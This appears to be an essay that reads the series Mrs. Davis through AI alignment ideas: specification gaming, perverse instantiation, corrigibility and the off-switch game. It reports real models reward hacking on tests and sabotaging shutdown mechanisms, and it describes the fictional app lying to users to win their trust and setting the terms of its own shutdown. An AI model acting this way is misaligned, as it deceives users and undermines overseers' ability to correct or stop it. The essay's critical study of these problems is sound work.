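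Joy's word "gaming" is close to the AI researchers' term "specification gaming", which means meeting the letter of a stated objective while missing its purpose. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, describes a well-known case. They trained a system on a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The boat ended up circling in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

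The boat did get its points, but destroying the Grail doesn't make any customer happier. The app therefore doesn't meet even the letter of its objective, unless it has read the slogan as equating complete satisfaction with the cup. It is more like a pupil who can't pass an exam and burns down the exam hall. The quest starts as a misreading, and it resembles gaming the objective only because of that misreading.

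### Wishes granted to the letter

Writers on AI have often borrowed old stories about wishes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that, including his food and his family. Russell calls the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective the King Midas problem. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had drawn on similar tales in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), including W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation after their son is killed by a machine at work. Wiener thought magic in such stories was dangerous because it granted wishes literally, and he expected the same danger from machines that pursue goals.

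Midas and the couple in "The Monkey's Paw" get what they ask for, which is gold and two hundred pounds. They don't mention the other things they care about, because it would never have occurred to them that they needed to. The Grail quest comes from a misunderstood idiom, so it is closer to the joke in which a man says "Make me a sandwich" to a genie and turns into one. That kind of mistake is funnier and also easier to fix, because the genie only needs to understand English better.

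Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, removed language from the problem in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that keeps rewinding time until a chosen event happens. Its owner wants to save his mother from a burning building. The machine can't interpret words such as "save", so he identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. The owner could require that she be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, and each new condition leaves out something else. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains everything the person values.

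Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his best-known example, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to touch the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their brains. These examples are closer than the Grail to the handbook's goal of "100 percent customer satisfaction", which is much the same as "make us happy".

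### But AI understands idioms now

The obvious objection is that software no longer makes the app's mistake. Any current chatbot can explain what a restaurant means by a Holy Grail. In SYFY WIRE's account, Joy tells Simone that algorithms misinterpret things all the time. That was a reasonable description of the programs Hernandez and Lindelof were reading about in 2020, and it would have been even more accurate in 2013. But the joke has dated as a forecast of how language models would fail, because although they do misread instructions, they seldom do so by taking a common expression literally.

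Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, took the objection further in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He pointed out that GPT-4 was good at judging which outcomes ordinary people would approve of, and took this as evidence that telling a machine about human values would be easier than Yudkowsky and others had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a clever machine to know what people want, and that the difficulty was making it act on that knowledge. Bostrom had made the same point in 2014. The AI in his example might well understand that nobody wanted electrodes, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

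The way companies train language models shows how a system can understand what people want without doing it. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it what people usually mean by what they say. Later it practises tasks, often with a program checking the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the checker sometimes gives full marks to work that doesn't do what the user asked for, training will strengthen the behaviour that produced that work, even if the model could explain why the user would be unhappy with it.

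METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, encountered this while measuring their abilities. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that some models had obtained high scores by exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problems. When METR asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, whether such behaviour was in line with the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Ten answers from one model are a small sample, and a model's account of its own conduct may not reflect what caused it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that o3 had misunderstood the task.

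Newer models still have this problem. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. A cheated run can count as a success because it passed the test, or as a failure because the work wasn't done. METR didn't consider the resulting figures robust. GPT-5.6 Sol can certainly distinguish a literal cup from a corporate slogan, but its testers still had trouble determining how much of its score reflected work that anybody wanted.

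These findings come from tests with automatic scoring, where a model has something definite to exploit, so they don't prove that chatbots disregard people's intentions in ordinary conversation. Barnett's point also has practical value, because developers can now describe what they want in plain language and have a second model check whether the work fits the description, which Joy couldn't have done in 2013. But the second model's verdict is also a score, and training can teach the first model to get a good verdict without doing what the developers described.

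A present-day version of Joy's app would therefore probably interpret the handbook's mention of the Grail as a reference to happy customers, and would not pursue the Grail itself. It could still try to make everyone on Earth a satisfied customer.

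## Does giving people what they want do them good in the series?

The field of pianos is the app's easiest success. The widower wanted his late wife's piano and got it. He was delighted, and his life is presumably a little better for having it back. Reactor adds that the app let him feel cared for and complete the quest himself by finding the right piano.

These four results don't always occur together. A satisfied rating records how a user feels about what the app has just done. The widower's wish comes true when what he wanted happens, even if he never hears of it. His life is better if it goes well over the years, which may have little to do with how pleased he was at a particular moment. Care depends on somebody else's reasons. A friend cares for him if she wants him to be well for his own sake, and would still want that if he never thanked her.

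In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. He thought they would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do things as well as feel that they have done them. Similarly, the app can tell a user something untrue and make her feel that she has found out what she wanted to know.

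### Celeste

Simone's mother, Celeste, wants to know what happened to her husband, Montgomery, who apparently dissolved in acid during a live television stunt three years before the main story. But she noticed his smell at the funeral, and she has cash-machine photographs that show him alive days after the stunt. She took the photographs to the app and asked whether Simone had helped him disappear. According to The Cinemaholic, the app knew that Simone wasn't involved but told Celeste that she was, because that was what Celeste wanted to hear.

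Simone learns of the lie in a diner, where the app, speaking through a customer, admits that it lies to people to gain their trust. By then the lie has done a good deal of damage. Celeste owns the acid-proof suit that Simone needs for the whale and won't give it up, because she assumes Montgomery sent Simone to fetch it. Connolly's *Mrs. Davis Director Alethea Jones Took That Heist Seriously* recounts that when Simone tries to steal the suit, Celeste catches her in a fake version of her own office, built on a soundstage.

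*Mrs. Davis Recap* reports the app's explanation for why Celeste would want to hear that her daughter had betrayed her: people often find it easier to hate someone than to admit their own faults. A crossbow in Celeste's workshop injured Simone as a child, and Celeste can avoid her guilt about that as long as she believes in the betrayal. Signal Horizon's *Mrs. Davis Episode 6 Review And Recap* gives the same explanation for her readiness to believe the app. The Cinemaholic suggests that the app had a less generous motive. If it had told the truth, Celeste would probably have turned against it, suspecting, correctly as the finale shows, that it was in on Montgomery's plan.

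### The truth in numbers

Some invented numbers show why an app built to satisfy its users would lie to Celeste. Suppose she rates its answer from 1 to 5 stars, and we could also measure how much the answer helps or harms her over the following years, with 0 meaning no difference.

| The app's answer (all numbers invented) | Celeste's rating | Long-run benefit to Celeste |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: Simone had no part in it | 1 | +4 |
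| The lie: Simone helped him | 5 | −3 |

An app that maximises ratings lies, because the lie is rated 5 and the truth 1. The harm doesn't affect its decision, so it would still lie if the −3 were −300.

Now suppose the developers change the objective to the rating plus *w* times the benefit, where *w* is the number of stars they think one unit of benefit is worth. The truth then scores 1 + 4*w* and the lie scores 5 − 3*w*, so the truth scores higher only if *w* exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. If *w* is 0.5, the truth scores 3 and the lie 3.5, so the app still lies even though its developers have included Celeste's welfare in the objective. If *w* is 0.6, the truth scores 3.4 and the lie 3.2, so the app tells the truth. The developers can't find the right weight by measurement, because they are deciding how much of Celeste's present contentment to give up for her later good.

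They would also struggle to fill in the last column. Celeste gives her rating just after she hears the answer, before any of the harm has happened. Asking her again three years later wouldn't help much, because she still believes the lie and would probably give it five stars again. To judge the benefit, she would have to compare her life with the one she would have had if she had known the truth, which she hasn't lived. Some of the harm also falls on Simone, who isn't asked to rate the conversation.

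The best defence of the lie is that Celeste wouldn't have believed the truth. Suppose there was only a one in four chance that she would, and that the truth does her no good if she rejects it. The expected benefit of telling her then falls from +4 to +1, and *w* has to exceed 1 before the app does so. But the app could instead have told her where Montgomery was, as it later told Simone, and she could have gone to look.

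In the finale, according to High On Films, Simone warns her mother, Celeste, that what she is about to see will hurt, then takes her to a storage unit and points to a piano. Celeste breaks it open and finds her husband's body. Afterwards the two women make peace outside a doughnut stand, which suggests that the truth was worth having. But it might have done Celeste less good three years earlier, when she would have heard it from an app without her daughter beside her.

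### Montgomery

Montgomery's trade had suffered because anyone could ask the app how a trick worked. He wanted to perform one that it couldn't explain, and he ended up asking it for help. According to SYFY WIRE, the trick was also a last attempt to reunite his family, and the app helped him with it and didn't kill him. He was supposed to survive the acid in the protective suit, hide inside the piano at his funeral and burst out in front of the mourners.

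He never came out. In most accounts, he lost his nerve when he saw how badly he had hurt his wife and daughter, and then died by accident. Den of Geek suggests he had a heart attack. High On Films instead says he realised that even a resurrection wouldn't win his wife's approval and chose to stay inside until he died. That version makes the app's help look much worse.

If Montgomery's death was an accident, the app is hardly to blame for it, because the trick it gave him was sound and was what he had asked for. But he wanted the trick for his family's sake, and the app knew Celeste and Simone well enough that it might have warned him how they would react. They also had wishes of their own, and the app satisfied his with a plan that required them to grieve for him while he was still alive. After he really died, it left them believing the wrong story for three years.

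### Wiley

Wiley wanted people to see that he wasn't a coward, so he took his wings at once in exchange for an expiration date, a day on which he had to die. In /Film's *Mrs. Davis Star Jake McDorman On That Finale Roller Coaster*, McDorman, who plays Wiley, calls this the coward's way. The app gave Wiley exactly what he asked for, but it did him no good. He still felt like a fraud after he had the bar code tattoo and the expiration date.

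When the date comes, he reports to a pyramid in the desert. A Transition Assistant called Dani puts him in a white robe and tells him that he will die that day. He replies that he can see it's all a set. She urges him to ask for mercy, as she once did, but he refuses. Then she shows him a roller coaster with a single seat and explains that, at a certain speed, it will cut off the oxygen to his brain and he will die peacefully. Den of Geek reports that the writers knew of a real design like this. In 2010 Julijonas Urbonas, a doctoral candidate at the Royal College of Art in London, drew up a hypothetical Euthanasia Coaster with a first hill of 1,600 feet and seven loops, each smaller than the one before.

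Wiley takes a last drink from his flask and tells Dani to press the button. He survives the ride. According to Connolly in *Mrs. Davis' Jake McDorman on Finding Real Drama in a 'Hyper-Real' Finale*, the experience was a con to shock him into believing that his life has worth. It works, and he leaves his cowboy boots behind and walks out ready to start again.

The con works only if Wiley really expects to die. McDorman discussed this with Hernandez and the director, Owen Harris, and decided that Wiley's talk of a fake was bravado, which Dani gradually wears down. He worried that Wiley's surrender would otherwise stop being heroic. McDorman says Wiley had already begun to change in the previous episode, when he freed the other members of the resistance and gave himself up. Asked whether Wiley makes his peace with the app, McDorman says Wiley finds peace within himself, and that it is "less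 clear" whether he feels he owes that peace to the app.

The fate of other people with expiration dates is also uncertain. If the execution is always a ruse, as most accounts say, the scheme may never have killed anyone. But in High On Films' version, Dani tells Wiley that the app has spared him because he surrendered to save his friends. A user who turned up for less noble reasons might not have been spared. McDorman thinks the pyramid clearly isn't the death camp the resistance feared, though he says the season doesn't fully settle the matter.

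Even if the ride is harmless, believing it is deadly can do harm. Wiley spent years believing he would die young, and a man strapped into what he thinks is an execution machine could have a heart attack, as Montgomery may have had in a piano.

### The Mother Superior

The Mother Superior of Simone's convent has more reason than most to resent the app, which brought about the sale of her home and scattered her nuns. But when Simone returns to Reno with the Grail, she finds that the Mother Superior has become a devoted user. According to *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All*, the Mother Superior sees the app as working with Christ and points out that people have found meaning in what it gives them. Looper says she considers it a net good for the world. The app gave her a way to serve, which she seems to have wanted.

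By this time Simone knows that the app began as a pitch to a chicken-wing chain, but she doesn't tell her. The Vulture essay approves of this, arguing that the app's silly origin needn't take away the meaning people found through it. Someone who knits jumpers for sailors hasn't wasted her time just because the charity that asked for them began as a tax dodge, though she has if there are no sailors. So a quest is open to objection if it is useless, as the windmill one may be. The essay counts the windmill among the good things the app has done, since it was broken and now turns, but a windmill that needs a cyclist can't give back more energy than he puts in. His satisfaction may be real, and he may feel part of something larger, while the work achieves very little.

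By not telling the Mother Superior about the chicken wings, Simone leaves her content with an incomplete picture, as the app does when it lies to Celeste. But Celeste had asked a direct question and the false answer hurt her daughter, while Simone's silence harms nobody.

The Mother Superior also gives the plainest example of care in the finale. She would rather Simone left the app running, and she knows that drinking from the Grail may make Simone's head explode, but she comes and stands next to her anyway. According to The Cinemaholic's *Mrs Davis Season 1 Finale Recap*, Simone asked her there partly so as not to die alone. The Mother Superior can't reduce the danger, and she will lose the app she believes in if Simone succeeds.

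### A robot puppy?

Betty Gilpin described the app to Connolly as "just a robot puppy" that tries to please people by telling them what they want to be true. Lindelof has said much the same about algorithms in general. The description fits the lie to Celeste very well, but not the scene in the pyramid, where Dani spends Wiley's last hour telling him what he least wants to hear.

The conversation in the diner doesn't fit either. Simone asks where her father is, and the woman speaking for the app finds the answer so horrible that she refuses to repeat it. She hands Simone her earbud, and Simone listens to the app directly for the first time. The finale shows that the app told Simone the truth, though The Cinemaholic had guessed after the diner episode that it soothed her with a story about faked photographs.

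Gilpin's description can still hold if happiness is measured over a lifetime. A person can hate every minute of a marathon and be glad of it for years. An app that added up a user's satisfaction over a lifetime would accept an hour of terror for Wiley if it expected decades of contentment afterwards. It would also lie to Celeste if it expected her never to find out. It would have a reason to be honest with Simone, because she needed something to offer Celeste in exchange for the suit, which she needed to reach the Grail. An app that aimed at better lives would have had just as good a reason to frighten Wiley, but it would have needed a much stronger justification for lying to Celeste. Lifetime satisfaction therefore explains more of the app's behaviour than either momentary pleasure or concern for people's welfare does.

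### Care, paternalism or luck

It is harder to say whether the app cared about Wiley, because the ride would look the same whatever the reason for it. One reason to think it did is that the ride fitted him so closely. He had asked for admiration, and the app arranged for him to discover that he could do without it. It also did this for the leader of a resistance movement that wanted to destroy it. Harris sees something similar in its treatment of Simone. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Director Discusses the Finale's Roller Coaster Ending*, he says the app brought something into her life that might not have existed otherwise, and that he doesn't know whether she is right to switch it off. Simone herself concludes that the app can satisfy people but can't care for them.

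Paternalism is a more modest description. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2002) defines it roughly as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Wiley hadn't consented to being deceived about his death, though he had agreed to die. Still, most people who learned that a friend had signed away his life for a badge would feel free to break the agreement, and telling Wiley beforehand that the ride was safe would have spoiled it. He could also have asked for mercy at any point. This is a respectable defence of the ride, but it doesn't excuse the expiration date, since the app had offered him that bargain and could have refused.

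The good outcome may also have been luck. The app has promised to end people's lives, but it is also supposed to keep them all satisfied, which it can't do if they are dead. A fake execution resolves this conflict. The app keeps its appointment with Wiley, and he goes home happier than he came. It could do all this without wanting anything for his sake. In that case, the fake execution wouldn't be paternalism on Dworkin's definition, which requires acting for the other person's good.

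We can choose between these explanations by looking at a case where satisfying someone and helping her require different actions. Celeste's is the clearest in the series, and there the app chose to satisfy her with a lie. It may have honestly judged that the truth would be too much for her, as people who care about each other sometimes do, but it told Simone that it lies in order to be trusted, which is a reason that concerns its own standing. Luck is therefore the most likely explanation of Wiley's rescue, although one lie can't settle the question.

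Users can't easily tell whether the app is doing them good or only giving them what they want. For most of the series, Simone believes that an explosion killed her horse, but the app had secretly put another horse in its place. Wiley brings hers back at the end as the app's parting gift. The gift is kind, but it also means the app let her mourn a horse it knew was alive. It has deceived people so often that when the windmill moves in the final shot, The Cinemaholic questions whether the app has really switched itself off or only told Simone what she wanted to hear.

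## Why does Simone switch the app off, and why does it let her?

At the end of the first episode, the app promises to switch itself off once Simone has destroyed the Holy Grail, and she spends the other seven episodes on that task. Nobody can enforce this bargain. According to SYFY WIRE, even Joy, who wrote the original code, can only guess that the app will keep its promise if Simone does her part.

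### What the Grail costs her

To destroy the Grail, someone has to drink from it, and Clara's head exploded when she tried. Clara's liver may protect Simone, but Simone's motive matters too. Connolly explains that Simone can't drink for a selfish reason, and that hatred of the app would count as one. According to Digital Trends' *Mrs. Davis season 1 ending, explained*, she has to do it for Jay, to release him from his restaurant. Simone took on the quest to get rid of the app, but to survive she now has to want Jay's release more.

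The Mother Superior helps by telling her what the app has done for people. Primetimer mentions string quartets the app sent to widowers' windows and bedtime stories it whispered to the anxious. The Mother Superior admits that some users care only about the wings, but thinks the wings remind people what they aspire to.

Simone then visits Jay for the last time. He has spent two thousand years feeding other people, so she makes him a sandwich from Joy's family recipe and tells him she is certain they will meet again. Back at the convent, she drinks the Mother Superior's whiskey from the Grail. Her nose bleeds, she screams, and the Grail bursts into light and dust, according to High on Films' *Mrs. Davis (Season 1 Finale) Episode 8*. She mails the dust to Arthur Schrodinger.

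Until then Simone could visit her God whenever she liked and ask him what to do. Gilpin told Connolly it would make sense for Simone to look for instant comfort somewhere else now, "like an AI", and compared her state to the first day out of rehab. So Simone gives up the app just when she has most use for it. Owen Harris, who directed the episode, told TVLine that her faith is probably stronger now that it doesn't rely on conversations with Jay.

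### The last conversation

Simone and Celeste are eating doughnuts after finding Montgomery's body when Simone asks her mother to speak for the app. Hernandez says the writers were always heading towards this scene and were "incredibly terrified" of it. She told SYFY, in an interview quoted in Looper's *Mrs. Davis' Creators Were 'Terrified' Of This Simone & Celeste Scene*, that they shot it twice because it was so important, and that Simone's decision had to feel earned and difficult.

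Simone begins by gently telling the app that she has met Joy, doesn't blame it for helping Montgomery and knows it never meant anyone harm. The app replies that it has made people feel better and given them a sense of worth and purpose. Simone doesn't deny this, but in the exchange quoted by Digital Trends she tells it, "You weren't made to care, you were made to satisfy."

In the first episode, a sailor claims that the app has ended war and famine. Simone disputes this. According to Primetimer, she accuses the app of trying to persuade people that such hardship is over, when it never will be. If she is right, some of that achievement is only something the app tells users through their earpieces. The series never settles how much, although the case for keeping the app depends heavily on the answer.

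The app then asks, in Celeste's voice, whether protecting a child from pain isn't "every mother's essential purpose". According to Den of Geek, Simone answers that nobody can avoid pain and that a mother's job is to help when it comes. Looper adds that Simone expects a mother to apologise when she has caused the pain. Celeste hears this too, and apologises for a crossbow injury she was responsible for.

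Before it shuts down, the app asks Simone to rate her experience from 1 to 5, and according to Popsugar she gives it five stars. Looper thinks she is telling the app what it wants to hear. If so, she is treating it much as it treated Celeste, though with less risk, since it won't be around to act on her answer. But she may mean it, because the app is about to do the only thing she ever asked of it.

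### Blank screens

Users everywhere receive a goodbye message, and then their phones show a blank green screen. The users look lost and frightened. A car crashes, and someone abandons a shopping cart in a car park. Connolly compares these minutes to the Sudden Departure in *The Leftovers*, when part of the world's population vanishes at once. Hernandez wrote the sequence without Lindelof and has never seen his earlier series.

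Harris told TVLine that he gets a little anxious when his phone has no signal, even if he doesn't need it. That kind of distress would soon pass. But if the app was also arranging food deliveries or keeping armies apart, the worst effects of switching it off would come later, and the series ends too early to show whether they do.

The final shot doesn't settle whether the app is gone for good. The last cyclist leaves the windmill, and in Looper's description the wind picks up and turns it. Harris told Connolly that this could be something spiritual or something mechanical. Digital Trends suggests that the app may be rebooting, but the wind alone could explain the movement. Joy's code is a better reason to doubt that the app is gone, because it is still public and anybody with a copy and enough computers could start again.

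### Why a machine would normally refuse

Lindelof told the Los Angeles Times that ChatGPT "doesn't want anything. We want things." Joy sees the app similarly and, Collins reports, insists that algorithms are code and not a form of life. It seems to follow that a program will let anyone switch it off, since it has no fear of death.

Many alignment researchers expect an AI to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot with the goal of fetching coffee could have a reason to stay on without valuing its own existence, if it worked out that being switched off would make the coffee less likely to arrive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so very different machines would all have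 a reason to stay on.

They would also have a reason to keep their current goals. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that a machine judges a proposed new goal by its present one. If it maximises the number of satisfied customers, it has a reason to stop its programmers from making it maximise healthy ones instead, because the change would leave fewer customers satisfied. This is true even if it understands that the programmers intended health all along.

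Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. It must let its programmers alter it or switch it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair its safety measures when they break, or report the fault, and it must remain correctable as it changes and builds other machines.

It is hard to make a machine obey its off switch just by rewarding it for shutting down. Suppose it expects 100 points for carrying on with its work and 20 for shutting down when someone presses the button, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will. Its expected score is 60. If it can prevent the press by telling a lie that loses it 5 points, it scores 95, so it lies. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 200 points, the machine scores more when the button is pressed, and it may do something alarming to make that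 happen. At exactly 100 points, it has no reason to interfere either way, but it also has no reason to mend the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues examined several refinements of this idea and found none that met all their requirements.

They were also sceptical about simply adding penalties for deception, because a machine that still gains from deceiving people will look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerator to a toaster that burns the bread, when a sensible engineer would redesign the heating.

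### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a machine that would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In their game, a machine can take an action worth *V* to a person, where *V* is negative if the action would harm her. The machine's goal is to do what is best for her, but only she knows *V*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she lets it go ahead when *V* is positive and switches it off when *V* is negative.

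Waiting therefore gives the larger of *V* and 0 in every possible case. A machine that doesn't consult her has to choose on the basis of the average value of *V*, written E[*V*], and can expect only the larger of E[*V*] and 0. It can't do better that way, because

E[max(*V*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*V*], 0).

The larger of *V* and 0 is always at least as large as both, so its average is at least as large as both E[*V*] and 0.

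Suppose the app is considering wrecking a nun's home to send her on a quest. It estimates a 0.6 chance that this will be worth +10 to her in the long run and a 0.4 chance that it will be worth −20.

| What the app does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her and waits | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The app does best to wait for Simone's decision, because she blocks a bad plan and allows a good one. Her choice whether to use the off switch gives the app information it can't get by itself.

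But if the nun makes the wrong decision a fraction *q* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 14*q*, which is still better than switching off as long as she is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time. Now suppose the app is 99 per cent sure that its plan is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*q*, so the app should go ahead without her if she is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time. This is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident machine will treat everyone this way, while a machine with too many doubts will keep stopping to ask and get little done. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the problem facing designers as a fine balance.

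The result also requires that the machine can learn about *V* only from the person's decision. The app can learn from billions of earpieces as well, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

A machine can also be unsure about the details while being wrong about what *V* measures. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that has to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers assume that they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off because it could then no longer drug them. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which similar programmer errors remove the incentive to follow shutdown instructions.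 The app resembles the machine in the drug example. It may be unsure which quest will please a user, but it is certain from page one of the handbook that its goal is to please her.

Real models don't always accept being shut down, as the app does in the finale. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to interfere with it.

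### Why does the app keep its word?

The app might care more about the Grail than about staying on, just as a coffee robot would accept being destroyed on delivery if it could get the coffee there no other way. This would explain why the app makes the promise but not why it keeps it, since Simone has nothing left to trade once the Grail is destroyed, and the app has lied to people before. Joy guesses that the app considers customer satisfaction settled once the Grail is destroyed, in which case it might have no reason to stay on. But then it would have little need to defend its record to Simone, as it does at the doughnut stand.

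Another possibility is that the app treats her wish as a customer request and tries to satisfy it. Its request for a rating fits this explanation, since companies often ask for one after closing a complaint. But granting her wish upsets everyone else. An app that counts satisfied people should refuse to please one nun if doing so upsets billions of users, unless it stops counting people once they are no longer users, in which case the shutdown leaves it with no dissatisfied ones. The explanation also doesn't account for the quest Simone has to complete first. If a request were enough, the app could have switched itself off in the kindergarten classroom.

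Den of Geek suggests that the app consents because it trusts only its harshest critic to judge its usefulness fairly. This explanation is the closest of the three to the off-switch game, since the app defers to someone who may know something it doesn't. A sworn enemy is usually a poor judge. The Grail partly solves this problem, because Simone couldn't have drunk from it out of hatred and survived, so she has had to find some good in the app by the time she decides. But the app made its promise in the first episode, when she still blamed it for her father's death. She can also tell the app how much it helped her, but she knows much less about how much it helped the widower with the piano.

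The app probably complies because the plot needs it to. The writers wanted a quiet scene between a mother and a daughter, and a machine that resisted shutdown would have turned the finale into the kind of AI story Lindelof was tired of. That is a good reason to write the scene this way, but it isn't evidence of what a real system with the app's objective would do.

The app's consent doesn't make it corrigible either. It sets the condition for its own shutdown, chooses the person who can meet it and deceives her along the way. Soares and colleagues want people to keep the power to switch a machine off, but here the app holds that power and uses it once, as a favour.

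### Deciding for billions

Nobody elected Simone to make this decision for the app's users. Joy gave her blessing, but Joy doesn't run the app or speak for its users, and the app doesn't consult them. The Mother Superior, a user herself, asks Simone to reconsider, then leaves the decision to her. In the SYFY interview that Looper quotes, Hernandez said that Simone is in effect saying "we got this now" in this scene, but most of the people in that "we" would have voted against her.

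A vote would have been hard to hold fairly, because users would have heard the campaign through their earpieces, from an app that tells people what they want to hear and had an interest in the result. Leaving the app on would also have meant deciding for other people, since the nuns had refused it and lost their convent anyway. High on Films defends Simone on the grounds that people shouldn't depend on an algorithm to tell them what to eat or how to live. But users who agreed could already take out their earpieces, and Simone takes the choice away from those who didn't. Her best argument is that switching the app off stops it from organising users against people who never joined.

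Even if Simone was right to end the app, she didn't have to do it that afternoon. A month's notice would have given drivers time to learn the roads and hospitals time to make other arrangements. Simone doesn't ask the app whether it would agree to wait, and the series doesn't say whether it would have.

The strongest objection to Simone's decision is that the app was doing good. The Vulture essay *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All* asks how much it matters whether a gift comes from someone who cares about you or someone who only wants to satisfy you: "You still got the thing!" It answers that satisfaction has little value and doesn't last, and that only caring can make the world better. That goes too far, because a hungry child who gets a meal from an indifferent machine has still eaten, and a vaccine works just as well if its manufacturer only wanted the money. If the app had ended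 famine, and famine would return without it, Simone's point about caring would be a poor reason to switch it off.

Her distinction matters most when satisfying people and helping them require different things, as in the app's lie to Celeste. But that is a reason to repair the app rather than switch it off. Someone could delete the line from the handbook, stop the app from lying and make it leave convents alone. Simone never considers this, perhaps because nobody in the series could do it. Joy has given up programming, and the app has offered only one wish. If the app had been corrigible, people could have fixed its faults and kept what it did well, such as the string quartets.

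### A Luddite nun

Brian Merchant approves of Simone's decision. When he wrote his Los Angeles Times column about the series, he had spent three years on a book about the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. People now call anyone who is afraid of technology a Luddite. Merchant objects that the real Luddites understood the machines, had specific complaints about how particular ones degraded their work and gave others control over the workers, and fought back deliberately. He considers Simone a Luddite in this sense, and says that Hernandez and Lindelof responded enthusiastically when he mentioned the parallel.

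Lindelof's own version of it is less historical. He describes ten minutes of panic when he is out of phone range, followed by relief, and says the Luddites were after that relief, though they mostly wanted decent wages. He is more convincing about power. He says every parent he talks to thinks that they and their children spend too long looking at screens, but "we don't have the institutional power" to change it. In his view, people are hungry for the ability to say no.

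Simone has the kind of specific complaint Merchant has in mind, since she lost her home because of the app and believes it killed her father. But by the finale she knows it didn't kill him, and she has forgiven it for the rest. Her final reason for switching it off, that it can't care for people, would apply to any such program. She also acts alone and with the app's agreement, whereas the Luddites acted in groups against owners who sent for soldiers. Although its leader was wearing the app's wings, Wiley's resistance is more like the Luddites.

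Merchant connects Simone's mission to the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a halt to AI development. He doubts the motives of some signers, particularly Elon Musk, who was building his own chatbot. But he welcomes the letter as a rare chance to ask whether people want a technology at all. He lists reasons to hesitate: a few large companies control most AI services, and software that copies the work of writers and illustrators may drive down their pay. Neither he nor the show's creators reject AI altogether. Lindelof was open to using ChatGPT to suggest ideas in a writers' room.

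The pause the letter called for was much milder than Simone's shutdown. Laboratories would have stopped training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and could have resumed afterwards. Nobody would have lost a service they already relied on, whereas Simone permanently removes a system that most of the world uses every day. This suggests a practical reason to slow down early, since it is easier to delay a machine that nobody depends on yet. No pause followed, and the laboratories went on to release systems much more powerful than GPT-4, which millions of people now use.

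## What did critics think the series was about?

Merchant took Simone's shutdown of the app as a serious suggestion about technology. Most other critics thought the app stood for something else, such as advertising, bad television or God. The critics had also seen different amounts of the story. Brian Tallerico of RogerEbert.com watched the whole season before it began, while John Mulderig (2023) judged the series on two episodes in *TV Review*, written for the Catholic agency OSV News. Anyone who had seen only those two episodes didn't know about Joy or Buffalo Wild Wings and had good reason to expect a more sinister machine.

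### A mirror that sells chicken

The Vulture essay *Mrs. Davis Wasn't Really About AI After All* compares both the app and ChatGPT to a funhouse mirror. They take pieces of what people have already made and return them slightly distorted, so that people don't recognise their own desires. The Grail quest, a well-worn story that the app presents to Simone as her destiny, is a good example. The essay is apparently by Kathryn VanArendonk, whom *Should We Be Scared of Buffalo Wild Wings?* credits with an analysis of the finale.

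Anyone with something to sell can use such a mirror. In the bleakest version of her argument, VanArendonk treats AI as a distraction from corporate greed, which she thinks is what really consumes the world. She calls AI "digital Soylent Green", after the 1973 film in which a popular food turns out to be made mainly from human corpses. Companies turn people's data into more of what people like, and nobody notices that people are the ingredients.

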